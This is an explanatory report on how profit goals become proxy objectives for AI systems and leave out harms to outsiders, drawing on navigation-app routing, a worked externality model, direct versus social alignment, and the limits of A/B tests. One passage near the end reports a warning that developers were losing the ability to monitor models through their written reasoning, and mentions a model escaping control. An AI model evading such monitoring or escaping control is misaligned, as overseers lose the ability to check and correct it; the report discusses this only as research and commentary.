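# How commercial incentives shape the goals given to AI systems, and which effects on society those goals leave out

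## What an AI system's objective is and who sets it

Companies build and buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly to earn or save money. A video site trains a program to choose the next clip, and an insurer replaces its call centre with a chatbot. Neither program can pursue profit directly, because nobody can compute how much each clip or reply will add to it. Someone has to turn the business goal into a narrower one that a computer can pursue. This narrower goal is the system's objective, which people train or instruct the system to achieve and use to measure its performance. The people who set the objective also decide, often without meaning to, whose gains and losses the system will take into account.

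### From a financial target to a training score

The translation has several levels, and different people are in charge of each. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, describes a chatbot that a marketing firm licenses to lawyers for their websites. The bot answers visitors' easy legal questions and collects contact details for the rest. The firm's executives set the top-level goal, which is a financial target for revenue, profit or the share price. Profit figures arrive too late to guide decisions, so managers watch product metrics that should rise and fall with it, such as the number of lawyers who hold a licence or the number of potential clients the bot brings in. These metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of what they really want, as when a website's owners count clicks because they cannot count usefulness.

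Engineers then choose the reward signal, the score a model is trained to raise. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, advises them to pick a user action that is easy to observe and trace to the system, such as clicking a link or downloading an app. It advises against having the model work out whether the user is happy or whether the product improves anyone's well-being, because both are so hard to measure. This is sensible engineering, and it produces a score that measures only what users do on the screen.

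Companies know that the training score is incomplete, so they check other metrics too. In one of Zinkevich's examples, an engineer improves a model that predicts app installs, and the install rate rises in a live trial. The team drops the change after someone points out at the launch meeting that daily active users have fallen by 5%. Such checks help make up for the narrowness of the training score, at least where the company stands to lose. But the metrics they use are engagement, active users, revenue and advertisers' return on investment. Zinkevich assumes that readers also want to "make the world a better place", which none of these metrics measures.

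The last level is the instruction, a goal stated in plain words. A business that rents a large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They might tell it to answer only questions about the company's products, or to ask for a phone number before going into detail. The person who writes them knows the company's sales targets but usually has little idea which scores shaped the model in training.

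A business goal can lose some of its meaning as a company turns it into a task for a model. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and it wanted the dealers to keep buying. Its project manager took this to mean improving "lead quality", and the business side defined a good lead as someone the particular dealer could finance. The data scientists then found that few dealers reported whom they had approved, so the team fell back on credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. The team used a market rule of thumb that put the cut-off at 500, so the models ended up predicting whether a person's score was above 500. For people with scores near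 500, the models did at best slightly better than chance, and the company halted the project.

Each step had a practical reason, usually missing data, but the steps ended up leaving out the differences between dealers. Even the first version did not consider whether a loan would benefit the borrower. Passi and Barocas conclude that teams rarely have ethical considerations explicitly in mind when they settle such formulations. Their evidence comes from one company, though they saw similar dynamics in its other projects.

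### Developers, deployers, users and everyone else

Two companies may share the work of setting an objective. The developer builds and trains the model, and the deployer uses it in its own product or workflow. For the lawyers' chatbot, the developer is the company that supplies the ready-made chatbot software, and the deployer is the marketing firm. For Google Maps, Google is both developer and deployer.

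Users are the people who deal with the system directly, here the visitors with legal questions. They may not be the paying customers, who here are the lawyers, and the two groups can want different things. A bot that answers more questions well pleases the visitors but sends the lawyers fewer clients. *Setting and Measuring Goals* acknowledges that the firm may even intend the bot to give up on a hard question. An affected third party is anyone else who feels the effects, such as the defendant in a case that the bot helped someone bring, or the judge who hears it. The firm's numbers change when customers cancel or users leave, but third parties have no service to cancel or stop using.

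Economists call an effect of this sort an externality: a harm or benefit to people who did not agree to it and are neither compensated nor charged for it. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) gives the standard examples of pollution, a negative externality because the factory's neighbours breathe the smoke, and scientific research, a positive one because people who did not pay for it can use its findings. An objective that counts only effects on the firm and its customers leaves out both kinds of effect.

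### A navigation app, level by level

A navigation app's goal might be to get each driver to the destination as fast as possible. Its owner wants revenue from advertising or from businesses that pay to use its maps. That revenue depends on drivers continuing to use the app, so the product team wants routes that drivers are glad to follow.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives a published example of a reward signal. It describes how Google's researchers scored every road segment in a worldwide network based on its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type. The recommended route is the one with the highest total score. The researchers set the scores using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people wanted from what they did. Training adjusts the scores until the best-scoring routes resemble the ones that users drove.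 One measure of success was the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's, which rose from about 43% to 50% for cars. The scores can reflect preferences other than speed, such as a dislike of hills or rough surfaces. But because the data contain only drivers' trips, the scores leave out what people along a street think of the drivers.

Businesses that build on a routing service set the last level of its objective. For example, a parcel company that buys routes from the mapping firm TomTom can choose among several profiles. "Fastest" minimizes travel time, while "short" and "eco" balance time against distance or fuel. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) lists these profiles alongside those of TomTom's competitors, and none of the descriptions mentions people near the road.

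Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road where two small cars may not be able to pass each other. It carries 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day, according to *You Can Get There From Here* in Communications of the ACM. After an accident on the nearby motorway, navigation apps would send 600 drivers down it, some in lorries with 50-foot trailers. The detour may well have looked quicker to each driver, but the residents got the traffic. As residents, they are neither users nor customers, so no metric at any level records them. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) point out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that Waze, the Google-owned traffic app, has no explicit feedback channel for non-users affected by its routes.

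Navigation apps respond to delay. When the city of Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections, traffic slowed, the apps picked up the lower speeds, and the streets no longer ranked as good shortcuts. The residents' interest entered the objective only after the city had turned it into a delay for drivers. Waze runs a programme through which town halls can report roadworks and other disruptions. But a councillor in Rungis, a small town near Paris, told AlgorithmWatch, for *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*, that a town of its size rarely has the staff to make full use of the programme.

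It is harder to say how often side streets are harmed. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 separate English-language press stories about problems from 2010 to 2023, 59 of which mentioned traffic redirected onto residential routes or shortcuts. Because the search targeted problems, the collection is good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but not of how often they occur. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported older figures from a research team led by Alexandre Bayen, in which drivers following app directions spent many more minutes on low-capacity roads.

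Cornacchia and colleagues got a different result when they simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from real navigation services. Traffic converged on highways and main arterial roads. In Florence, those roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 18% when no driver followed the services to 36% when all did. Italian cities restrict access to some zones, and the services' routes already respect those restrictions, so the results might differ in an American suburb. The neighbourhoods beside main roads often lie at the edge of the city, and the journal version of *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* warns of more pollution and noise there.

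The drivers themselves can also lose time. Suppose 4,000 cars cross a town each morning by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The bridge comes first on one route and last on the other. The cars split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app reveals a residential street that takes two minutes and leads from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. The first driver to use it needs 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 minutes. The app's recommendation is correct for that driver and for each one after. Once all 4,000 follow it, every car uses both bridges and the trip takes 40 + 2 + 40 = 82 minutes. No driver gains by switching back alone, because a bridge and a wide road now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

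This is a version of Braess's paradox, and it rests on an externality among drivers. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that a driver who joins a busy road delays each other driver by only a few seconds, but the seconds add up across a long queue, and the other drivers did not choose the delay. An app that minimises each trip separately also leaves out these delays. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (Keimer and Bayen, 2017) reports that, in a model of California's I-210 corridor, travel times on the freeway and the surrounding arterial roads level out once about 17% of motorists use an app. No driver can then do better by switching, but the pattern need not be efficient for drivers as a whole.

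Real networks often produce better results than the four-road puzzle. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google Maps simulation of Salt Lake City in which the app's routing cut average travel time by 6.5%. In their own heavy-traffic runs, emissions in Milan fell by 19% to 22% when every driver used Google Maps or a TomTom profile, while in Rome high use of Bing Maps raised them by 9%. They measured emissions rather than journey times, so their results are only indirect evidence about the slowdown. TomTom's eco profile followed much the same curve as the others, which suggests that a greener goal for each trip does not solve a problem caused by all the trips together.

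### Missed goals, misstated goals and harmful ones

When an AI system does damage, people tend to say that it "went wrong", a phrase that covers three different failures. The first is that the system misses its goal. In Rungis, for example, a crossroads jammed every morning, and a volunteer map editor and the mayor discovered that Waze's map miscategorized streets and did not account for a new bypass. Better data fixes this kind of failure, and everyone involved wants it fixed.

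The goal may also misstate what the company wants. During wildfires around Los Angeles in 2017, some navigation apps routed drivers into danger zones because the roads there were empty. No navigation company wants to send its users into danger, but the apps used travel time as a proxy for how good a route was, and travel time doesn't account for fire. Proxies are especially likely to fail in this way when someone optimizes hard for them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

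A goal may also state exactly what the company wants, but reaching it harms other people. This happens on Hall Lane when the detour does save ten minutes. In AI alignment terms, such a system has direct alignment, because it pursues its operator's goals, but lacks social alignment, because it doesn't take account of everyone it affects. The rest of this report is mainly about this kind of harm, but it also covers misstated goals because the two often occur together. At least three of the heavy vehicles that the apps sent down Hall Lane bottomed out and needed a tow, so the same directions were bad for both drivers and residents.

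Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put the harm to others into a formula. Let θ stand for a system's settings, U(θ) for what the company gains from them, B(θ) for the benefit to society, and B̂(θ) for the version of that benefit in the company's specification. A well-meaning company looks for settings where it cannot improve U or B̂ without hurting the other, and among these picks θ\*, the ones with the highest B̂. Had it known the true B, it would have arrived at θ°. The externality is

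ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°),

and a negative value means that society loses. If the residents are missing from B̂, ΔB can be negative although the company tried to be fair. Kulynych and colleagues expect a larger gap where the company has no incentive to care about B in the first place.

Overdorf and colleagues object to treating such harms as design accidents, because doing so rules out in advance the possibility that a company chose its objective on purpose. They are right to keep that possibility open, but the harms from routing could also have a technical explanation. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a smart-cities research centre at Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM that the algorithms must find routes on the fly and "can't do a whole lot of thinking". Macfarlane's colleague Ismaeel Babur added that routing people by whether they have any business on a street is a much harder problem. Macfarlane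 also knew of nothing that the companies had changed inside their routing systems, which is equally consistent with a hard problem and with a lack of incentive to solve it. On Hall Lane, the town provided the remedy by making the road one-way after studying the traffic for about a year.

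## Why a profit-seeking firm leaves out harm to others

The navigation companies had little financial reason to spare the residents of Hall Lane, however hard the technical problem was. Economists have a general argument, much older than AI, for why companies are so often in this position. They assume that the people who run a firm choose whatever they expect to earn the most money. Some effects of those choices, called externalities, never reach the firm's accounts. When the most profitable choice hurts outsiders in this way, the firm does more of the harmful thing than would be best for everyone taken together.

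A profit-seeking firm can leave out harm to others even if nobody there wishes anyone ill. But a particular firm may still have reason to avoid the harm. Its founder may care about something besides money, angry customers may leave, or the cheapest option may also be the cleanest.

### A firm that picks 5 when society would pick 3

Suppose a video site can choose how strongly its recommender pushes people to watch one more clip. If the strength of the push is x, the site's daily profit, in thousands of dollars, is 10x − x². Profit rises at first because more viewing brings in more advertising, then falls because the extra clips cost more to serve than they earn. The push also does harm worth 4x to other people, such as the families and workmates of viewers who stay up too late.

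Profit, 10x − x², peaks at x = 5. If the site also had to count the harm, 4x, it would maximise 6x − x², which peaks at x = 3.

| Who decides | x | Profit before any charge for harm | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, bearing none of the harm | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The firm, bearing a quarter of the harm | 4.5 | 24.75 | 18 | 6.75 |
| Society | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Raising x from 3 to 5 earns the firm another 4 and increases the harm to other people by 8. The best choice for society, x = 3, still leaves a harm of 12, because stopping altogether would give up a profit of 21. The firm's choice does not depend on the size of the harm. If each unit of x caused a harm of 40 instead of 4, society would be best off if the site stopped pushing, but the firm would still pick 5.

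If the firm bears a quarter of the harm, perhaps through lawsuits or lost customers, it maximises 10x − x² − x and picks x = 4.5. A firm that bears a share s of the harm picks x = 5 − 2s, and the total falls short of the best possible one by 4(1 − s)². Making the firm bear 25% of the harm therefore cuts the shortfall from 4 to 2.25, a reduction of 44%. The first increases in s help the most because the last units of x were earning the firm very little.

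The same argument applies to benefits to others. Suppose that x is the scale of an AI research tool and that other people gain 4x from discoveries they can use for free. The total benefit is then highest at x = 7, where it is 49, but the firm still picks x = 5, where it is 45. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that self-interested people do too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them. The argument therefore implies that companies will neglect some of the most useful kinds of AI, and it doesn't support reducing AI across the board.

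### Direct and social alignment

A video site whose recommender does exactly what the company wants, at x = 5, has direct alignment without social alignment. Both terms come from *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022). Korinek and Balwit criticise writers on AI alignment for often leaving open whose goals a system should share. They cite the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and they point out that the operator may want something that greatly harms others. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so they mostly set aside the division of labour between developer and deployer.

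Direct alignment requires the operator to work out what it wants and convey this to the system, which must then turn the goal into the right actions. It can fail at any of these three steps. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, who builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants fair results. The program still reproduces the old bias because it relies on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get the fair results he wanted.

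Mark, by contrast, builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. He finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation and keeps running it. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what he wants but harms other people. In another version, Mark did not foresee the polarisation and is dismayed by it. Korinek and Balwit class that version as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system a goal that was too narrow by his own standards. The software and the damage are the same in both versions, so anyone trying to tell the two failures apart would have to look at what Mark does once he knows about the polarisation, rather than at the recommender.

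The two kinds of failure can occur together. Ted's program frustrates Ted and harms the applicants it wrongly rejects. Korinek and Balwit count unfair discrimination as an externality.

Korinek and Balwit first describe an ideal case of social alignment, in which society can rank all the options an AI system might face, and builds and controls the system itself. Social alignment would then be direct alignment with society as the operator. A perfectly altruistic company could achieve the same result, but an altruist who misjudged what other people wanted would in effect be a dictator.

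A ranking like this needs a way to weigh one person's gains against another's losses, which economists call a social welfare function. The totals in the table come from a utilitarian function, which adds up everyone's gains and losses, here with every dollar weighted equally. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person. If the tired families are the worst off and nobody compensates them, x = 0 ranks highest under that function. The claim that society would pick 3 therefore depends on a moral choice between welfare functions, which can't be made using the algebra alone.

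Voting may not settle which goal to give an AI system, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people are deciding whether a site should rank clips by watch time, by viewers' survey answers or by date. Ann prefers them in that order. Bea prefers surveys, then date, then watch time, and Cal prefers date, then watch time, then surveys. Watch time beats surveys, surveys beat date, and date beats watch time, each by two votes to one.

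The Marquis de Condorcet noticed such cycles in 1785, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then it must let a single person dictate the result. The theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings. Adding up dollars avoids this result by also using how much each person gains or loses, but then somebody has to decide how to compare one person's dollar with another's.

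Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering. People may broadly agree that option A is better than B and better than C while disagreeing about B and C. A system is socially aligned if its choices fit the comparisons people agree on, and misaligned if they contradict them. Near-universal agreement is enough, so society can hold that saving lives is good even if a few people disagree. Rights are a common way to write such agreements down, since they protect certain things and leave the rest open. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so the ordering leaves more pairs of options unranked for humanity than for a town.

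This is workable, but in the video-site example it means the firm's choice of 5 counts as misaligned only if people broadly agree that 3 is better. Many of them like the free videos and may not agree. The partial ordering is most useful for clear abuses and doesn't settle many of the disputes over what a recommender should favour.

Where people do agree, Korinek and Balwit describe two ways a system can become misaligned. The operator may break an existing norm, legal or customary, as when a lender uses a biased algorithm. AI may even help enforcement here, since regulators can check one algorithm more easily than the separate judgements of many loan officers. Or the norm may not exist yet. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments could watch only the most important suspects, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI removed much of that labour before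 the law had caught up. In this second case, a company can comply with every rule and still do harm, so stricter enforcement alone will not help.

### Harm that travels through prices and wages

Korinek and Balwit include lower wages for workers displaced by AI among its externalities. Economists call these pecuniary externalities because they reach people through market prices, and standard welfare economics treats them differently from harms such as factory smoke. Suppose chatbots reduce the demand for call-centre staff and hourly pay falls by $2. For each hour the staff still work, they lose $2, which the employer keeps or passes on to customers, whereas nobody gains from the cough that a factory's smoke gives a neighbour.

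In an idealised economy, with competition everywhere and a market for everything people care about, price changes like this move money between people without reducing the total. Displaced workers find jobs where they are more useful, and they have insurance against bad luck in the meantime. Adding their lost wages to the harm in the video-site example, without subtracting the employer's matching gain, would therefore overstate the total harm.

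Korinek gives several reasons why actual job losses are worse than that. Workers cannot insure fully against unemployment, partly because full insurance would weaken the incentive to work hard. A job also provides company, structure, status and a sense of purpose, which people cannot buy separately when they lose it. Workers' families and neighbourhoods suffer too, which is an ordinary externality. Finally, most people may dislike a transfer of income from workers to shareholders even if it leaves total income unchanged.

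Korinek's most general reason is that the theorem behind the "invisible hand" does not cover the direction of technological progress. The theorem states that markets use existing resources efficiently under ideal conditions. Even perfectly competitive markets could lead inventors to replace workers when it would be better to make those workers more productive. This is a good reason not to assume that market incentives have produced the right kind of AI, but it would take evidence to show that they have produced the wrong kind.

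Society has decided to allow some harms that occur through prices. If a company improves its AI and takes customers from a rival, the rival's owners and staff may lose heavily. Korinek and Balwit still call the system socially aligned at the level of the whole society if consumers benefit and the company obeys the law, because existing norms permit competition.

### What customers gain and companies do not collect

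Defenders of the industry can point out that profits don't include most of the good that a new technology does. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 3% of what society gained from major new technologies between about 1950 and 2000. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and finds a similar pattern for chatbots.

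In March 2026, they asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. For 115 million users over twelve months, this comes to about $172 billion a year. The companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14.2 billion. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen has since estimated the yearly value at $183 billion for July 2026, with more users than in March but a slightly lower value per user.

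Half of the users in the March survey would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12% turned down even $500, and this group accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. The calculation caps everyone at $500, so it may understate what these people would want. But the choices were hypothetical, and people might act differently if offered real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that their study is not a full welfare analysis, since it leaves out externalities such as digital addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

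The value a customer gets beyond the price is not strictly an externality, because the customer agreed to the deal, but it affects the firm's decision in a similar way. A company that cannot collect the full value of its product to users has too little reason to provide more of it. In the video-site example, suppose viewers gain 6x beyond anything the site can charge for, while other people still lose 4x. The best x for society is now 6, so the firm's choice of 5 is too low.

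So the argument from harm cannot, by itself, establish that there is too much AI, but it better supports criticism of how AI is designed. The video site makes separate choices about whether to make its videos more informative, which viewers value, and whether to start the next one automatically at midnight, which may cause most of the harm. A firm can do too little of the first and too much of the second, even if the total benefit is large. The gains also go mainly to users, and their enjoyment of a chatbot doesn't compensate people on a street like Hall Lane for the traffic noise.

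### Whether reputation fills the gap

A company that harms outsiders may lose customers, staff or investors who disapprove. This damage to its reputation makes the firm bear part of the harm, which raises s in the example. Korinek observes that if enough shoppers insist on eggs from well-treated chickens, the market will supply them, but only if the shoppers know how the chickens live. It is unclear how much of the harm a firm bears through its reputation when the victims are not customers.

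The best evidence comes from pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that had broken environmental rules. They measured how far a company's shares fell on the news, after accounting for movements in the rest of the market, and compared the loss with the fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any loss beyond those costs may reflect damage to the company's reputation. The shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost, so reputation could explain little of the loss.

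Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced that result. In newer data they found smaller share-price falls and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly also worked on the earlier study, so the check was not wholly independent. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covers 73 events at power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 that created ill will without making the product worse or betraying the trust of workers or suppliers. The stock market did not react significantly overall. The study interprets this to mean that firms suffer only for harming customers or suppliers.

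AI companies may be more exposed than oil companies to pressure over the harm they cause, because they depend on scarce researchers, some of whom have strong views about harm. Korinek and Balwit think that norms among developers limit what gets built. Still, the pattern seen with pollution probably holds for a navigation app or an advertising system, because the people they harm often don't know which company to blame.

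### Not knowing and not caring

The main alternative to the incentive explanation is ignorance. Companies may not know about the harm and would gladly avoid it if they did. The car-loan project that Passi and Barocas observed drifted from its purpose largely because data were missing. If ignorance is the cause, the remedy is information, such as the impact assessments that Korinek and Balwit recommend, modeled on those for highways and pipelines. Such assessments may not be enough if the cause is incentives, because a company could learn of the harm and continue anyway.

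The two explanations are hard to separate because incentives affect what companies find out. In the video-site example, a firm that bears none of the harm picks 5 whether each unit causes other people 4 or 40 in harm. A study of the harm could not change its decision, so it has no commercial reason to pay for one. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm has a reason, because the findings could change its decision. Taxes and liability could therefore lead firms to study the harm they cause as well as reduce it.

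People also avoid knowing things that would oblige them to act. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) cites an experiment in which half of the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another study, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after being warned that the visitor might be a fundraiser. A company's failure to measure a harm is therefore weak evidence of its innocence, and its response after an outsider has measured the harm is much better evidence.

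### What managers owe to outsiders

The economist Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that managers should pursue profit even if they know about the harm their firm does to others. A corporate executive works for the owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In Friedman's view, an executive who uses company money to cut pollution by more than the law requires is spending other people's money on a public purpose. He saw this as levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is the job of an elected government. He also doubted that executives would know how to spend the money well, or that shareholders would keep them on if they tried.

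Friedman's defence of profit-seeking is more careful than its reputation suggests. He did not deny that companies pollute, and he accepted that some matters need political decisions. He did not object to a firm improving the town where it is a major employer if this helps it attract good staff, though he called it hypocritical to present such spending as social responsibility. But his defence depends on the rules being good enough. He argued that everyone in a voluntary deal either benefits or stays out of it, but an externality is a harm to someone who was never part of the deal. Where AI creates a harm that no law or custom yet covers, a manager who follows Friedman has permission to go ahead.

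Hart and Zingales accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same. Friedman's division of labour, in which companies make money and shareholders decide what good to do with it, works for charity, since a shareholder can give away a dividend as easily as the company can give away its profit. It fails when the same act produces both profit and damage, and shareholders cannot cheaply undo the damage afterwards. In their example, Walmart's refusing to sell high-capacity gun magazines may do more good than donating the proceeds to gun control. A recommender system's effects on its users' families seem similarly inseparable from its profit.

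In their simple model, a clean policy earns $100 and does no damage, while a dirty one earns $150 and does $60 of damage, for a net gain to society of $90. Let λ be the weight that a shareholder gives to the damage, from 0 to 1. The shareholder votes for the clean policy if 100 is greater than 150 − 60λ, which requires a λ above 5/6, so even a fairly conscientious shareholder with a λ of 0.8 votes for the dirty policy. λ plays the same role as the share s in the video-site example, except that it comes from conscience instead of a bill.

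Takeovers can defeat the shareholders who do pass the test. A buyer who cares only about money can offer, say, $120 for the clean company and then make it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who would have voted against the change take the money. A buyer with a conscience would lose money doing the reverse, because it would pay $150 for a dirty company and earn $100 from it once clean. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that American takeover law has since reduced this danger, but that the drift may continue because boards and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

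Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on the broad lines of company policy. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report that shareholders have become much more active on social and environmental issues, sometimes pushing for steps that may lower a company's market value. But voting has the problem of Ann, Bea and Cal, and the 2017 paper concedes that maximising market value might be second best if shareholders' values differ enough. The people who bear the harm also get no vote unless they own shares, so they depend on shareholders' consciences and on shareholders' willingness to act when a less scrupulous competitor might take the business.

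### The case against profit itself

In *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026), Nick Couldry argues that deep misalignment with human life is inevitable when powerful computing serves almost exclusively economic ends. His main evidence is an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki warned that the company was losing its ability to monitor its models through their written reasoning. He still wanted to pace AI's improvement of itself rather than halt it, arguing that it was "the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

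The example supports the claim that competition can outweigh a danger the company openly acknowledges, but it is weaker evidence that this is inevitable. Couldry reports that three weeks later OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release. The decision shows that a profit-seeking company can give up a launch, but it is weak evidence of how such a company treats harms that fall only on outsiders, because a model that escapes control would threaten OpenAI too.

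Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's "like" button, makes a milder version of the case in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026). He writes that the button was meant to connect friends but became a tool for capturing attention because "addiction is more profitable than connection". An AI that does exactly what people ask will do whatever the economy rewards them for asking it to do. Rosenstein would change those rewards through taxes and subsidies, and by giving citizens a direct say over budgets, land and banks. He thinks regulation alone will not be enough because companies find loopholes and buy influence over the politicians who write the rules.

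That claim about politics is the real point of disagreement. In the video-site example, a firm that bears the whole harm picks 3 and still maximises profit, so an economist can blame the missing charge rather than the profit motive. But if companies can always prevent such charges, the distinction has little practical value. Hart and Zingales, who are not hostile to markets, also have limited faith in the political process. Yet companies evidently do not always succeed, since governments tax cigarettes, as Rosenstein notes, and the polluters in the share-price studies paid substantial legal penalties.

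Changing who owns AI would not remove every pressure either. Couldry's list of economic ends includes competition between nations, which would affect a state-owned laboratory at least as strongly as a private one. Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), prefers purpose trusts to plain public ownership. These trusts would put profit below a variety of public purposes, so that different priorities could coexist. A trust with education as its purpose would have no shareholders, but its engineers would still need a score to train on, and they might well choose test results.

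## How a business goal becomes a measurable target

A company that makes thousands of small decisions a year about its product needs a target that costs little to measure, gives results soon, and shows the effect of a particular change. Clicks appeal to a video site for these reasons, and test results appeal to an education trust for much the same ones, since the trust can compare classes to see which change in teaching affected the results.

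Harm to outsiders usually fails all three tests. Suppose the video site's autoplay keeps people up late, and their coworkers have to cover for them the next day. The site has no records about the coworkers, so it would have to pay for a survey. The tiredness may take months to build up, and nobody at the office can tell whether autoplay, a new baby or a rival site caused a colleague's bad morning. The harm is also spread across many people. If a million coworkers each lose ten minutes, the total is large, but hardly any of them would think of complaining.

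### What an A/B test can and cannot detect

Companies settle many product decisions with A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on live users. To test autoplay, for example, a video site's engineers first choose a metric to judge it by, such as minutes watched over seven days. Software then randomly assigns users to group A, which keeps the old version, or group B, which gets autoplay. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. After a week, the engineers compare the two groups' averages and calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. If group B watched more, chance would rarely produce such a difference, and no other important metric has dropped, they switch autoplay on for everyone.

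*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms run experiments, based on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, and OpenAI has A/B tested new versions of ChatGPT. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months. The participants all agreed that their companies care most about business results over a quarter or a year, and that ordinary tests are too short to show them.

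Even when a test is long enough, the result that matters may be too small to see. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains the problem at Netflix. A subscription service knows at the end of a test who has cancelled, but most changes to a recommender barely affect cancellations. Suppose 90% of subscribers normally stay, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of d in that share, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group then needs about

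n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / d²

users. A rise of one percentage point takes about 11,000 users per group. A rise of a tenth of a point takes 1.1 million. Companies therefore judge most tests by engagement, which reacts more strongly. Chou proposes a weighted average of the two effects, with more weight on retention in larger tests. Chou also shows that a company with a good proxy should run more and smaller tests, and in those the proxy gets more of the weight.

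This shortcut usually serves the company's own interests. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results 95% of the time. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a lower figure from the same evaluation, a precision of 79% for launch decisions. About one in five of the launches favoured by the early data were therefore not supported by the later data.

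The known exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook once turned off several quality signals, including one against clickbait, in the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and overtook the comparison group's by three months. Nobody knows how common such reversals are, because companies seldom run tests long enough to find them. Both companies were also still measuring use of the platform. Even a perfect forecast of the video site's active users next year would not show how the site affects its viewers' workmates.

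Another weakness of the comparison between users is that it assumes the version one person gets does not affect anyone in the other group. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most online tests of machine learning models break this assumption, even where the users have no links to one another. In a marketplace such as Airbnb, for example, if some hosts are charged higher fees and their listings become less attractive, guests may book with a neighbour in the other group. The neighbour's gain makes the fee look more damaging than it would be if every host paid it.

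Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured this distortion in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. In some clusters of similar listings, they assigned the higher fee to each listing separately. In the other clusters, they assigned it to every listing or to none. They estimated a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing from the listing-by-listing test, but at least a fifth of that came from interference.

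An A/B test can completely miss harm to people outside the test. Suppose a navigation company gives half the drivers around Newtown a new shortcut down Hall Lane. The residents are in neither group. Even if the company measured noise on the road, the test would provide no control road for comparison. If the traffic delays all drivers equally, the test also misses the delay, because it adds the same amount to both groups' travel times. The company could compare whole towns instead, as Airbnb compared clusters, but such tests are much less sensitive, and the company would still need a reason to measure the noise.

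### What happens when a system optimises the proxy

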